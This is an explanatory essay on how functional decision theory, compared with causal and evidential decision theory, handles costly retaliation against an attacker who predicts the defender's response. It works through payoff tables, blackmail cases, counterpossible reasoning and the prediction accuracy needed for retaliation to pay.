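# Functional decision theory and retaliation against an attacker who predicts the response

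## Why is retaliation that costs more than it gains a puzzle?

Deterrence means preventing an attack through the prospect of retaliation. Much of the writing on it grew out of the Cold War nuclear standoff, but economists find the same structure in price wars, lawsuits and, more recently, cyberattacks. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) write in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* that an adversary who looks ahead will not start hostilities if he faces a credible threat of strong enough retaliation. The traditional worry, they add, is that the retaliation might not be credible.

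Retaliation is a puzzle because it happens after the attack, when the damage is done and deterrence has failed. If hitting back repairs nothing and leaves the defender worse off, a defender who considers only what she can still affect will not hit back, and an attacker who understands this has nothing to fear. But if the attacker can see that a defender would hit back anyway, she may never have to. The defender who is willing to make a pointless sacrifice therefore ends up better off than one who is not, and it is not obvious what a rational person should do.

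*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes functional decision theory (FDT) as a rival to the two standard theories of rational choice. According to FDT, an agent should choose the output of her decision procedure that would be best, counting everything that depends on that output, including other people's accurate predictions of it. A minimal example of the problem shows what is at stake for a defender.

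### One attack, one response

The game has two players, an attacker and a defender. The attacker moves first and either attacks or refrains. If he attacks, the defender either retaliates, which harms him but adds to her own losses, or absorbs the loss and does nothing. The game then ends.

| What happens | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, defender absorbs | −L = −100 | g = 20 |
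| Attack, defender retaliates | −L − c = −110 | g − h = −30 |

L is the defender's loss from an attack (100), c is her further loss from retaliating (10), g is the attacker's gain (20), and h is the harm that retaliation does to him (50). The payoffs include everything each player cares about, so −110 is worse for the defender than −100. For now, the attacker predicts perfectly, every attacker is responsive, meaning that he refrains when he predicts retaliation, and the defender retaliates either always or never. Three more symbols are needed when these assumptions are relaxed. The attacker's prediction has accuracy p, a share u of attackers are unresponsive (they strike whatever they predict), and the defender retaliates with probability r.

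Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes it, they begin with the final outcomes, work out what the last player would choose there, and treat that choice as settled when analyzing the move before it. After an attack, the defender gets −100 if she absorbs it and −110 if she retaliates, so she absorbs it. The attacker can work this out too, so he compares 20 for attacking with 0 for refraining. He attacks, and the defender ends up with −100.

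If the defender is instead someone who retaliates, and the attacker knows it, he compares −30 with 0 and stays away. The defender gets 0, which is 100 better than the sensible defender got, and she never loses the 10 from retaliating because he doesn't attack.

The exact figures do not matter much. The puzzle needs c to be above zero, so that retaliation is not locally worthwhile. An act is locally worthwhile if its consequences from the moment of choice on are better than those of the alternatives, holding the past fixed. The puzzle also needs g to be above zero and h to be greater than g, so that an attacker gains if the defender absorbs the attack and loses if the defender retaliates. Perhaps surprisingly, a larger h does not make retaliation more worthwhile for the defender at the last step. If retaliation did 5,000 worth of harm instead of 50, the defender would still be comparing −110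 with −100.

Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, a chapter of his game theory textbook, finds the same thing in nuisance lawsuits, which a plaintiff files only in the hope of a settlement. If a trial would cost the plaintiff more than he can expect to win, the defendant can refuse to settle, because the plaintiff would lose money by carrying out his threat to go to trial. This holds even if the trial would cost the defendant far more than the plaintiff.

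### Empty threats

If the defender announced in advance that she would retaliate, the attacker would ignore her, because he could work out that retaliating would still leave her worse off. Rasmusen analyzes a business version of this problem. A monopolist earns 300 if a rival stays out of the market. If the rival enters, sharing the market gives the monopolist 50 and the rival 40, while a price war gives the monopolist 0 and the rival −10. Once the rival is in, the monopolist would lose 50 by fighting and gain nothing, so the rival enters. In Rasmusen's analysis, adding a stage at which the monopolist warns of a price war changes nothing, because the rival has no reason to believe him.

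Successful deterrence is, however, an equilibrium by the older and weaker standard of Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only her own. The attack game has two. In one, the attacker attacks and the defender absorbs the attack. In the other, the attacker refrains and the defender stands ready to retaliate. The second is an equilibrium because the attacker would go from 0 to −30 by attacking, and the defender would gain nothing by giving up her readiness to retaliate, since no attack is coming and she gets 0 either way.

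According to Econlib, the economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter test, called subgame perfection, in 1965. He later shared a Nobel prize for work of this kind. The test requires the strategies to remain in equilibrium if the game starts from any later point, including points the players never reach. The readiness to retaliate fails this test because, once an attack has happened, retaliating loses 10. The usual diagnosis, given in the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*, is that many such threats are empty, since a player who had to act on one would only hurt herself by doing so.

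Calling a threat credible here means only that the person who makes it would want to carry it out when the time came. Credibility doesn't depend on how sincerely she makes the threat or how much damage it would do.

Rasmusen has a further reason for siding with Selten. If the monopolist is certain that nobody will enter, planning to fight does not lower his payoff, but if there is even a small chance of entry, perhaps through a lapse of judgement, he does better by planning to share. Similarly, if an attack comes by accident one time in a hundred in the attack game, a plan to retaliate has an expected payoff of −1.10 and a plan to absorb has −1.00. These figures are correct only if the chance of an attack is one in a hundred under both plans. An attacker who can predict the defender's response attacks the absorber every time and the retaliator only by accident. I think the dispute is mostly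 about whether one may hold the attacker's behaviour fixed while comparing the defender's plans.

An attacker is deterred by the belief that the defender will retaliate, so a convincing bluff would work as well as a real willingness to retaliate, without committing the defender to the losses of retaliating. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, grants that bluffing will generally be promising. He writes that it is likely to fail when the defender is an unconvincing liar or a group that has to decide collectively, or when the attacker is shrewd and knows the defender well. His example is a nuclear power that fears leaks and espionage. Bluffing also fails in the attack game, because the attacker sees how the defender decides and will expect retaliation only if the defender would actually retaliate.

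### What the example leaves out

People often retaliate for ordinary reasons, which the example deliberately excludes. The two players never meet again and nobody else is watching, so retaliation cannot build a reputation that discourages the next attack. It also recovers none of the loss and does not interrupt an attack still under way. The defender takes no pleasure in revenge. For a nuclear version of the case, MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, similarly stipulates that the defender's only relevant preference is to minimize the harm to everyone. Retaliating after an attack would only add to that harm.

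Any of these reasons would give the defender some benefit from retaliating, and a small benefit would be enough. If striking back recovered 15 of the lost 100, she would finish with −95 instead of −100, and she would not need a special theory to justify retaliating. In the model that Baliga and colleagues use, the defender receives such a benefit when she retaliates against the guilty party, which offsets part of her loss from the attack, but she has only a noisy signal of who the guilty party is. The defender in the attack game knows who attacked her, yet if she considers only what happens next, she still prefers not to retaliate.

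The example also leaves out commitment, a step taken in advance that removes or penalises the option of acting otherwise later. Thomas Schelling's illustration, quoted in *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, is a driver who threatens to ram a car in his way and has to arrange things so that he must collide unless it moves. The defender has no such device, so when the attack comes she is free to retaliate or not.

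### Prediction and the theories of choice

The attacker in this game is a predictor, someone who forecasts an agent's choice by modelling how the agent decides and then acts on the forecast. Philosophers have argued about predictors since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, who invented it. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The contents will not change now. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

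Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes leaves her $1,000 richer whatever it contains, so under CDT she takes both. Because the predictor foresaw this, she typically gets only $1,000. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act one would most like to learn one had chosen. The agent would expect $990,000 on learning that she had taken only the opaque box, but $11,000 on learning that she had taken both, so under EDT she leaves the $1,000 behind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts efficacy, which is bringing about a good outcome, with auspiciousness, which is doing what is a sign of one.

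Ordinary EDT also recommends against retaliation, even though retaliators tend to be left in peace. The agent in Newcomb's problem has not looked inside the opaque box, so her choice can still be good news about its contents, but the defender has already seen the attack. If the attacker is even slightly fallible, so that retaliating after an attack is possible, her choice to retaliate is no evidence against an attack she has already seen, and it means losing another 10. She therefore absorbs the attack under EDT, as she does under CDT, and an attacker who predicts either kind of defender will attack.

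So far the defender has been comparing acts, but she could compare policies instead. A policy is a rule that assigns a response to each thing the agent might observe. It is close to what game theorists call a strategy, which gives an instruction for every point at which the player might have to move. The defender's two policies are "if he attacks, absorb" and "if he attacks, retaliate". Against an attacker who predicts her, the policy of retaliating is better, since it is worth 0 and the policy of absorbing is worth −100. Once he has attacked, however, the act of retaliating is worse, since it is worth −110 and the act of absorbing is worth −100.

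A causal decision theorist can accept that. Many defenders of CDT say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They may concede that a rational person would prepare for it by cultivating a disposition to take one box, while insisting that taking one box is still irrational when the moment arrives. By the same reasoning, it would be rational for the defender to become a retaliator before any attack, if she knew how, but irrational for her to retaliate afterwards.

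Kavka doubted that a rational and morally good defender could intend to retaliate. She can pledge to herself that she will strike back, but on his account, an intention is rational only if her disposition to act comes from her reasons for acting, and all her reasons are for having the intention, not for carrying it out. Kavka was thinking of moral reasons against retaliating, chiefly the millions of innocent people a nuclear reply would kill, but the difficulty remains without them. As MacIntosh sets it out, someone who picks the best available act in every choice cannot rationally retaliate, and if she can intend only what it would be rational to do, she cannot make a credible threat.

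Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an agent who follows FDT doesn't need binding precommitments, because she can adopt whatever predisposition is best on the fly. For the defender, this would have to mean that she is willing to lose the 10 by retaliating after an attack, even though nothing forces her to, and that this willingness is rational. The question is whether a rational defender can be disposed to retaliate without outside help.

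## How does functional decision theory decide whether to retaliate?

Under FDT, the defender treats her decision and the attacker's prediction of it as two results of the same calculation. When she considers absorbing the attack, she imagines that her way of deciding leads her to absorb it and that the attacker, who understands how she decides, foresaw this, rather than expecting her to strike back. She therefore counts it as a serious disadvantage of absorbing that it goes with being someone worth attacking.

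### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems are subjunctively dependent when they compute the same function, because both depend on what that function outputs. In their example, two calculators on opposite sides of the globe compute 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, an observer can be fairly sure that the other does too, even though no signal passes between them and their circuits may have little in common.

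To extend this to a predictor, they assume that she bases her forecast on some representation of the agent, such as a mental model, notes on paper or a computer simulation. To the extent that the representation is accurate, her forecast has to match the agent's choice, just as the two calculators' displays match. Possible errors weaken this link but don't remove it. For example, a cosmic ray might disrupt one of the calculators, but its display would still be good evidence of what the other shows.

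Ordinary cause and effect is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris shows would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

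Retaliators might suffer fewer attacks for reasons unrelated to prediction. If islanders tended to be vengeful and islands were hard to reach, for example, islanders would retaliate more often and suffer fewer attacks. But an islander who gave up retaliating would be no easier to reach, so under FDT she ignores that correlation. She counts the attacker's restraint in favour of retaliating only if he held back because he had worked out, however roughly, what she would do.

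The attacker doesn't have to think like the defender. Arbital's *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else* illustrates this with Parfit's Hitchhiker. A selfish traveller is dying in the desert, and an equally selfish driver will take her to the city only if he can read in her face that she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. The driver has his own goals and makes his own decisions, but he and the traveller both answer the question of what she does once she is safe, first when he guesses and again when she decides whether to pay. In the attack game, the attacker and the defender both answer the question of what the defender does after an attack.

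Yudkowsky and Soares write that an agent who follows FDT thinks it foolish to imagine her choice changing while an accurate forecast of that choice stays the same, but that she does not believe her choice changes the past.

### Three equations

EDT, CDT and FDT are all rules for maximizing expected utility, which is the value of the possible outcomes averaged according to their probabilities. They differ in how an agent should imagine an act when she is deciding whether to perform it. Yudkowsky and Soares write the three rules like this:

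EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's beliefs as probabilities, x for what she has observed, and a for an act open to her. V is the value of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value given whatever follows the bar. argmaxₐ gives the act with the highest expected value. G is a graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which.

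Under EDT, the agent supposes she has learned that she will perform the act and updates all her other beliefs to fit.

Under CDT, she uses the do operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for reasoning about causes. She sets the variable for her physical act directly, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. Yesterday's prediction is not downstream of today's act, so it does not change.

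Under FDT, she applies the same operator to a different variable, the output of her decision function for her situation. Her act and any accurate prediction of it both depend on that output, so changing the output changes both.

FDT appears on both sides of its own equation. On the right-hand side it is only the name of a variable in the agent's model of the world, so the equation isn't circular. She can use the name before she knows the value, just as she can write "6288 + 1048" before doing the sum.

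The most important difference for the defender is how she uses the observation x. Under EDT and CDT she conditions on it, so once she has seen the attack, she discards every possibility in which there was none. In the FDT equation, x appears only in the name of the variable. Seeing an attack determines which output she varies, namely the one her function returns for the input "attack", but she still considers the possibilities in which the attacker stayed away.

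The agent still believes what she sees. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the scenarios she weighs to notes on scratch paper, which she uses to choose and doesn't treat as beliefs about what is happening.

Their fullest worked example is Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent following CDT or EDT takes the visible million as given and compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking one, so she takes both. An agent following FDT still counts the possibility that the second box is empty, even while looking at a full one. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she values taking one box at about $990,000 and taking both at about $11,000, so she takes one.

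At one point in this example, Yudkowsky and Soares include the observation in the formula for FDT, but they leave it out of their arithmetic. They have to leave it out, because an agent who also conditioned on the full box would be back to comparing $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. The defender is in much the same position, except that she has seen bad news.

### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

The closest case to retaliation in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper is Mechanical Blackmail, which is about refusing blackmail. They do not discuss retaliation by name.

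A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent, and has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the agent can stop it, by wiring the blackmailer $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and she predicts perfectly. The agent then learns by letter that the program is running.

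An agent who follows CDT or EDT pays the blackmailer, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she runs the program. Both kinds of agent would have paid beforehand for a way to commit themselves to refusing.

Under FDT, the agent compares what would happen for each output her decision function could return for the input "blackmailed". If it returns "pay", the blackmailer almost certainly runs the program and the agent loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", the blackmailer almost certainly leaves her alone and she loses nothing. So she refuses, even after receiving the letter. If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, the agent's choice depends on how often they happen.

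The case comes from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which calls its version counterfactual blackmail. The victim is a wealthy artificial agent that trades on the stock market. A researcher who has obtained the agent's source code and can predict it perfectly has built a virus that would crash the market, costing the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. The researcher would deploy the virus and then demand $100 million to keep it from activating. He is very risk-averse and deploys it only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

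Soares and Fallenstein argue for refusing by comparing policies. A designer would do better to build an agent that refuses than one that pays, because the researcher would never use the virus against an agent that refuses. A designer who followed CDT would agree, but an agent that followed CDT would pay as soon as the virus was out, since $100 million is less than $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein propose that the agent should choose as its designer would, by first finding the best policy and then doing what that policy prescribes for what it has observed.

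They also argue more generally that an agent that chooses policies can still condition on everything it observes when that is best, while an agent that always conditions on its observations sometimes can't follow the best policy. Choosing policies therefore can't do worse, provided that one judges the results from the standpoint held before the observation. Decision theorists call this way of judging updateless, and a critic would dispute that it is the right standpoint after the observation. Soares and Fallenstein admit that ignoring what one has seen may seem strange. In a sense, they write, the agent acts as if it couldn't tell whether it was really observing the virus or was only part of the blackmailer's prediction.

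Paying the blackmailer corresponds to absorbing the attack, and refusing corresponds to retaliating.

| What happens | Mechanical Blackmail: agent, blackmailer | Attack game: defender, attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The other side holds off | $0, $0 | 0, 0 |
| She pays, or absorbs | −$1,000, +$1,000 | −100, 20 |
| She refuses, or retaliates | −$1,000,000, −$1,000,000 | −110, −30 |

In both the blackmail case and the attack game, the other side acts only if it expects the agent to give way. Once it has acted, standing firm is worse for both sides than giving way. The blackmail case is a much harsher test of FDT, because standing firm costs the agent $999,000 more than giving way, to avoid a loss of $1,000. In the attack game, the defender would lose an extra 10 to avoid a loss of 100.

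Refusing to wire the money still differs from retaliating in one way. The agent who refuses does nothing, and the blackmailer's program does the damage, while a defender who retaliates acts against the attacker. Schwarz's referee report on the paper, later posted on his blog as *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case in which the victim does act against the blackmailer. Stormy knows about an indiscretion of Donald's and considers blackmailing him. If Donald refuses to pay, he exposes her as a blackmailer, and his indiscretion becomes public too. Both suffer, and Donald would be better off paying. Stormy can see this, so it is in her interest to blackmail him. If she knew that he would expose her even though it would hurt him too, she would leave him alone.

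Donald's refusal amounts to retaliation because it harms Stormy, leaves him worse off than paying would, and comes after the blackmail. Schwarz uses the case to illustrate the usual view that people sometimes do better by being irrational, and he thinks that Donald, once blackmailed, should pay.

### The attack game with 99% accuracy

Suppose that the attacker predicts the defender's response correctly with probability p = 0.99, whether or not the defender would retaliate, and that every attacker is responsive. The attacker has just attacked.

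Under CDT and EDT, the defender conditions on the attack, so she compares −110 with −100 and absorbs, as before.

Under FDT, she varies what her function returns for the input "attack":

Retaliate: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−110) = −1.1

Absorb: 0.99 × (−100) + 0.01 × 0 = −99

If her function returns "retaliate", 99 in 100 potential attackers foresee it and stay away, and the other one attacks by mistake. If it returns "absorb", 99 in 100 attack, and the other one wrongly expects retaliation and refrains. So she retaliates. The attack has already come, so retaliating leaves her with −110, but under FDT she should choose by the average over attackers who read her correctly and those who don't, which is −1.1 for retaliating.

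Her graph for the calculation starts from her function's output for the input "attack". This output has arrows to her response and to the attacker's prediction, which also depends on a separate variable for whether he predicts accurately. The prediction has an arrow to his decision to attack or refrain. His decision has an arrow to her response, because she uses her function's output for "attack" only if he attacks. His decision and her response both have arrows to her payoff.

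A defender who follows CDT could draw a similar diagram, with her predisposition in place of her decision function's output. But she sets the variable for her response, and no arrow leads from that variable to the prediction.

If the attacker predicted perfectly, the FDT value of retaliating would be exactly 0. Oddly, that value would come entirely from a scenario in which the agent does not retaliate, because nobody attacks her. Schwarz points this out for blackmail. He concludes that the theory has to be about what would happen if the agent's decision function returned a certain output for a certain input. It can't be about what would happen if she performed the act, since it is trivially true that if she were to retaliate, she would retaliate. He advised Yudkowsky and Soares to state the theory only in terms of the function's output.

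FDT differs from CDT in two respects here, and the defender needs both to favor retaliation. FDT judges whole policies from the standpoint held before the attack, and it counts more than what her choice causes. If she adopted only the first, and the attacker had already made up his mind about her, her choice of policy could not affect the chance of an attack. Absorbing the attack would then be the better policy, as in Rasmusen's argument about the monopolist.

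Soares and Fallenstein show the same thing with a variant they call retro blackmail. The researcher bases his prediction on the agent's original source code, and the agent can rewrite itself after he has taken the code but before he decides whether to deploy the virus. A CDT agent will not rewrite itself to refuse payment, because it cannot causally affect the copy he is studying. They calculate that it might even pay $49 million to avoid the change. A version of CDT that chooses policies by their causal effects also pays the blackmailer.

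EDT would recommend retaliation with just one change, which is to have the defender judge policies from her standpoint before the attack. Judging them by the news they would bring, she would get −1.1 for retaliating and −99 for not retaliating. This version of EDT would still have trouble with the islanders, whose vengefulness is correlated with safety for reasons unrelated to prediction.

### Choosing acts or policies

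The equation for FDT ranks single acts, even though Soares and Fallenstein argue in terms of policies. In two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent varies her whole policy at once. They use single acts in the paper for simplicity, and write that, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in dilemmas with several agents.

In the two-agent attack game, the defender has only one observation to respond to, so choosing a response to "attack" is the same as choosing a whole policy.

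Whether the defender chooses each output separately or chooses a whole policy could matter if the attacker had more than one opportunity to strike. Suppose that he can attack by day or by night and predicts her perfectly. If she would retaliate only by day, he attacks at night and she gets −100, the same as if she would never retaliate. She gets 0 only if she would retaliate at both times. If she starts out inclined to absorb any attack, and considers changing one output while holding the other fixed, she sees no gain from either change. If she compares whole policies instead, she finds that retaliating at both times would deter him.

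### Supposing a false output

The arrow from the defender's decision function to the attacker's prediction is there because the game stipulates that the attacker is a predictor. FDT has no general account of when to draw such arrows, and this is its main technical gap.

A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the defender's function returns "retaliate" for the input "attack", it could not have returned "absorb", just as 6288 + 1048 could not have equalled 3159. But to compare the two responses, she has to suppose each output in turn, and at least one of these suppositions must be impossible. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition a counterpossible. Nobody has a general method for working out what would be true if a function returned a different output from the one it does.

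Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. Their equation avoids the problem by assuming that the agent already has a graph showing how a change in the output would affect everything else. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but no equivalent method exists for the arrows FDT needs. Yudkowsky and Soares describe finding one as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, add that a full statement of FDT would also need an account of when two algorithms are similar. A defender would need that account too, because a real attacker would have only a rough model of her. She would have to know whether the model was close enough to her way of deciding for his prediction to vary with her way of deciding.

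Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that the difficulty of reasoning about impossible suppositions is "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent who follows FDT only needs to answer specific questions, such as how a particular predictor's forecast would change if her algorithm had a different output. People already seem to do this fairly well when they notice that somebody is trying to predict them.

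The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so a mathematician who supposes it is false might be supposing something true. A defender who understands FDT, however, can work out that she would retaliate, so to evaluate absorbing the attack she must suppose something she knows is false.

Schwarz has three worries about suppositions of this kind. The first is based on how mathematicians refute a false claim. They suppose it is true and accept whatever they can derive from it, including contradictions. If the defender reasoned the same way, she would conclude that if her function returned "absorb", the attacker both would and would not attack. Every option would then lead to every outcome, so she could not compare them.

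Schwarz's second worry is about probabilities. The defender presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic while she supposes the false output. But elementary arithmetic implies that the output is false, so she would be certain of some statements and also of something they rule out. Her degrees of belief would then violate the laws of probability. This is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who claim that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which provides a foundation for maximizing expected utility, also applies to FDT. According to Schwarz, the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities still obey those laws when she supposes something.

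Finally, Schwarz points out that philosophers understand suppositions best when they concern a particular event at a particular time. The claim that a function returns a certain output for a certain input is general, with no time or place, and it is unclear what else should change when we suppose it. In particular, it is unclear whether a defender who supposes a different output for one situation may hold her outputs for other situations fixed. This matters in the case of the attacker who can come by day or by night. If the defender's outputs for day and night must change together, she gets the benefit of changing both when she varies only one.

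Yudkowsky and Soares had already claimed in the paper that the difficulty is technical when he published these comments, but he was commenting on the paper and not replying to that claim. The worry about contradictions, at least, had already come up in technical work. Soares and Fallenstein examine an idealized procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and looks for a mathematical proof that some policy leads to each. In the attack game with a perfect attacker, it would start with the outcome worth 0. It would find no proof that absorbing leads to that outcome, since the attacker would foresee absorption and attack, but it would find a proof that retaliating does, and so return "retaliate".

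Suppose someone uses the procedure to find the best option for a simple machine that always absorbs, facing an attacker who strikes no matter what he predicts. Retaliating would only make things worse. But one can prove that the machine doesn't retaliate, and anything follows from a false statement, so one can also prove that if it retaliated, the outcome would be 0. The procedure may therefore pick retaliation as the machine's best option. Soares and Fallenstein report that the procedure avoids this error when it evaluates its own options, but they do not regard the problem as solved. The procedure also needs a proof that a policy leads to a given outcome, so it is poorly suited to an attacker who is right only 99% of the time.

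Yudkowsky and Soares also defend FDT by arguing that CDT has the same problem. In a deterministic world an agent can perform only one act, so a defender who follows CDT must also imagine something that cannot happen. Schwarz disagrees that CDT requires impossible scenarios. He thinks that supposing an agent takes one box means supposing an ordinary scenario in which her decision function outputs taking one box.

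He also wonders why FDT needs the agent to suppose something mathematically false. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses a certain act in her present situation. That supposition is not impossible, because there could be such a person.

Kocurek develops this suggestion in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can name one particular function, or it can mean whichever function the agent would be using in the scenario she is considering. On the second reading, her algorithm could have had a different output because she could have run a different function. Kocurek argues that this is enough to produce the verdicts FDT's supporters want in the standard cases. The agent has to suppose something impossible only if she is certain which function she runs and holds that fixed in every scenario. Few people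 know which function they run, but he notes that an artificial agent with access to its own source code might.

For those agents, Kocurek answers the worry about probabilities by distinguishing the agent's language from the theorist's. An agent who supposes something impossible may use words like "not" and "and" in a deviant way, while the theorist describing her beliefs uses them in the standard way. Her degrees of belief can then obey the usual laws as the theorist states them. Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks the problem of impossible suppositions can be solved but that it is still open which solution is best.

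The milder supposition, that she is a different sort of person, is probably enough for the defender in the attack game. The attacker has studied her in particular, so he would have found out if she were someone who absorbs attacks, and the figures of −1.1 and −99 stay the same. If he had instead only heard that she follows FDT and predicted her response from the theory, supposing that she was a different sort of person would not change his prediction. To make his prediction vary with her choice, she would have to suppose that FDT itself had a different output, and nobody yet has a method for doing that.

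## How well must the attacker predict, and what do mistakes cost?

In the attack game, retaliation is an easy choice against an attacker who predicts correctly 99% of the time, but real attackers may be much worse at predicting people. Their mistakes matter because a retaliator loses more from each attack than an absorber does. She loses 110 in every mistaken attack, so her policy has to prevent enough attacks to make up for those losses.

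In Yudkowsky and Soares's Mechanical Blackmail problem, a program will publish damaging information unless the agent pays $1,000. They suppose that the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that an agent will pay. An agent who refuses then loses $1,000,000 in 0.09% of cases, or $900 on average. An agent who pays always gets the blackmail letter and loses $1,000. Refusing is slightly better, so an FDT agent refuses even after she gets the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her.

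Yudkowsky and Soares add that an FDT agent pays if the blackmailer's chance of error is 0.011%. This looks like a slip. At that rate, refusing would cost her only $110 on average, while paying costs $1,000. The two policies break even at 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100 on average. The slip does not affect the theory, but a reader who took the figure literally would think that FDT recommends paying a blackmailer who errs once in about 9,000 cases. By the paper's own reasoning, the agent should refuse to pay anyone who errs less than once in 1,000 cases.

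### The break-even accuracy

The blackmail figures allow for only one kind of mistake, which is targeting an agent who will refuse. In the attack game, the attacker can also make the opposite mistake and spare an absorber because he wrongly expects her to retaliate. Suppose that his accuracy is p in both cases. He attacks a retaliator with probability 1 − p, and she loses L + c each time. He attacks an absorber with probability p, and she loses L each time. Under FDT, the defender should therefore retaliate if

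(1 − p)(L + c) < pL

which is the same as

p > (L + c)/(2L + c)

With L = 100 and c = 10, the threshold is 110/210, or about 0.52, so the attacker only has to predict slightly better than chance. If retaliating made her lose 1,000 instead of 10, the threshold would be 1,100/1,200, or about 0.92.

If retaliating adds little to the loss from each attack, it can reduce total losses even when the attacker's predictions are weak. Suppose the attacker is right 55% of the time. Out of 100 opportunities, he attacks an absorber 55 times, and at 100 each she loses 5,500. He attacks a retaliator 45 times, and at 110 each she loses 4,950. She avoids losing 1,000 from the ten prevented attacks but loses an extra 450 by retaliating against the other 45. If c were 1,000 instead of 10, she would lose 49,500 over the same 45 attacks, far more than the absorber's 5,500.

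An attacker may be better at recognizing absorbers than retaliators, so a single figure for his accuracy can mislead. More generally, retaliation is the better policy if the chance of an attack on a retaliator is less than L/(L + c) times the chance of an attack on an absorber. With c = 10 this fraction is 10/11, so retaliation has to prevent more than one attack in eleven. With c = 1,000 it has to prevent more than ten in eleven. In Mechanical Blackmail, where refusing turns a loss of $1,000 into a loss of $1,000,000, a policy of refusing has to prevent more than 999 in 1,000.

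The threshold of 0.52 also depends on the attacker acting on his forecast, however poor it is, and a careful attacker might not. He gains 20 if the defender absorbs the attack and loses 30 if she retaliates, so he should stay away only if he thinks the chance of retaliation is above 40%. Suppose he knows that just one defender in 20 retaliates. If his forecasts are right 52% of the time and he forecasts retaliation, the chance that she will retaliate is still only about 5%, so he does better to attack. His forecasts would have to be about 93% accurate before he should stay away when he forecasts retaliation. So when retaliators are rare, weak prediction may not protect them, even if retaliating does them little harm.

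### Attackers who strike regardless

A retaliator gains nothing by being predictable to unresponsive attackers, and she pays the extra 10 every time one of them strikes.

Suppose that a share u of attackers are unresponsive and the rest predict perfectly. Only the unresponsive ones attack a defender who retaliates, so she loses u(L + c) on average. All of them attack a defender who absorbs attacks, so she loses L. Retaliating is better if u is below L/(L + c), which is 100/110, or about 0.91. Even if nine in ten attackers were unresponsive, the defender would do slightly better by retaliating, with an average loss of 99 instead of 100.

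If the responsive attackers also make mistakes, retaliating gains the defender pL − (1 − p)(L + c) on average when she faces a responsive attacker and loses her c when she faces an unresponsive one. Retaliation pays if

(1 − u)[pL − (1 − p)(L + c)] > uc

The table gives the highest share of unresponsive attackers at which she still does at least as well by retaliating.

| Accuracy of the responsive attackers | Highest u if c = 10 | Highest u if c = 1,000 |
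|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | Retaliation never pays |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | Retaliation never pays |

If the defender loses little by retaliating, she can be badly wrong about her attackers and still be right to retaliate. As the loss grows, more of them must both predict her response accurately and take it into account when deciding whether to attack, until nearly all of them must do so for retaliation to be right.

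### False alarms

The defender might also mistakenly believe that someone has attacked her and harm an innocent party in response. An absorber who makes the same mistake loses nothing because she doesn't retaliate.

Suppose the attacker predicts perfectly, so a policy of retaliating saves the defender the whole 100. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance she retaliates against an innocent party, which loses her 10 and does a further harm of 10,000 that she cares about as much as her own losses. The expected loss is 0.01 × (10 + 10,000) = 100.1. This is slightly more than the 100 she gains from deterrence, so she would do very slightly better to absorb every attack.

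A more accurate attacker would not help her here, because she can gain at most 100 from deterrence however well he predicts. The chance of a false alarm therefore has to be below 100/10,010, or just under 1%. If she lost only the 10 from retaliating in a false alarm, a 1% chance of one would reduce her expected payoff by only 0.1.

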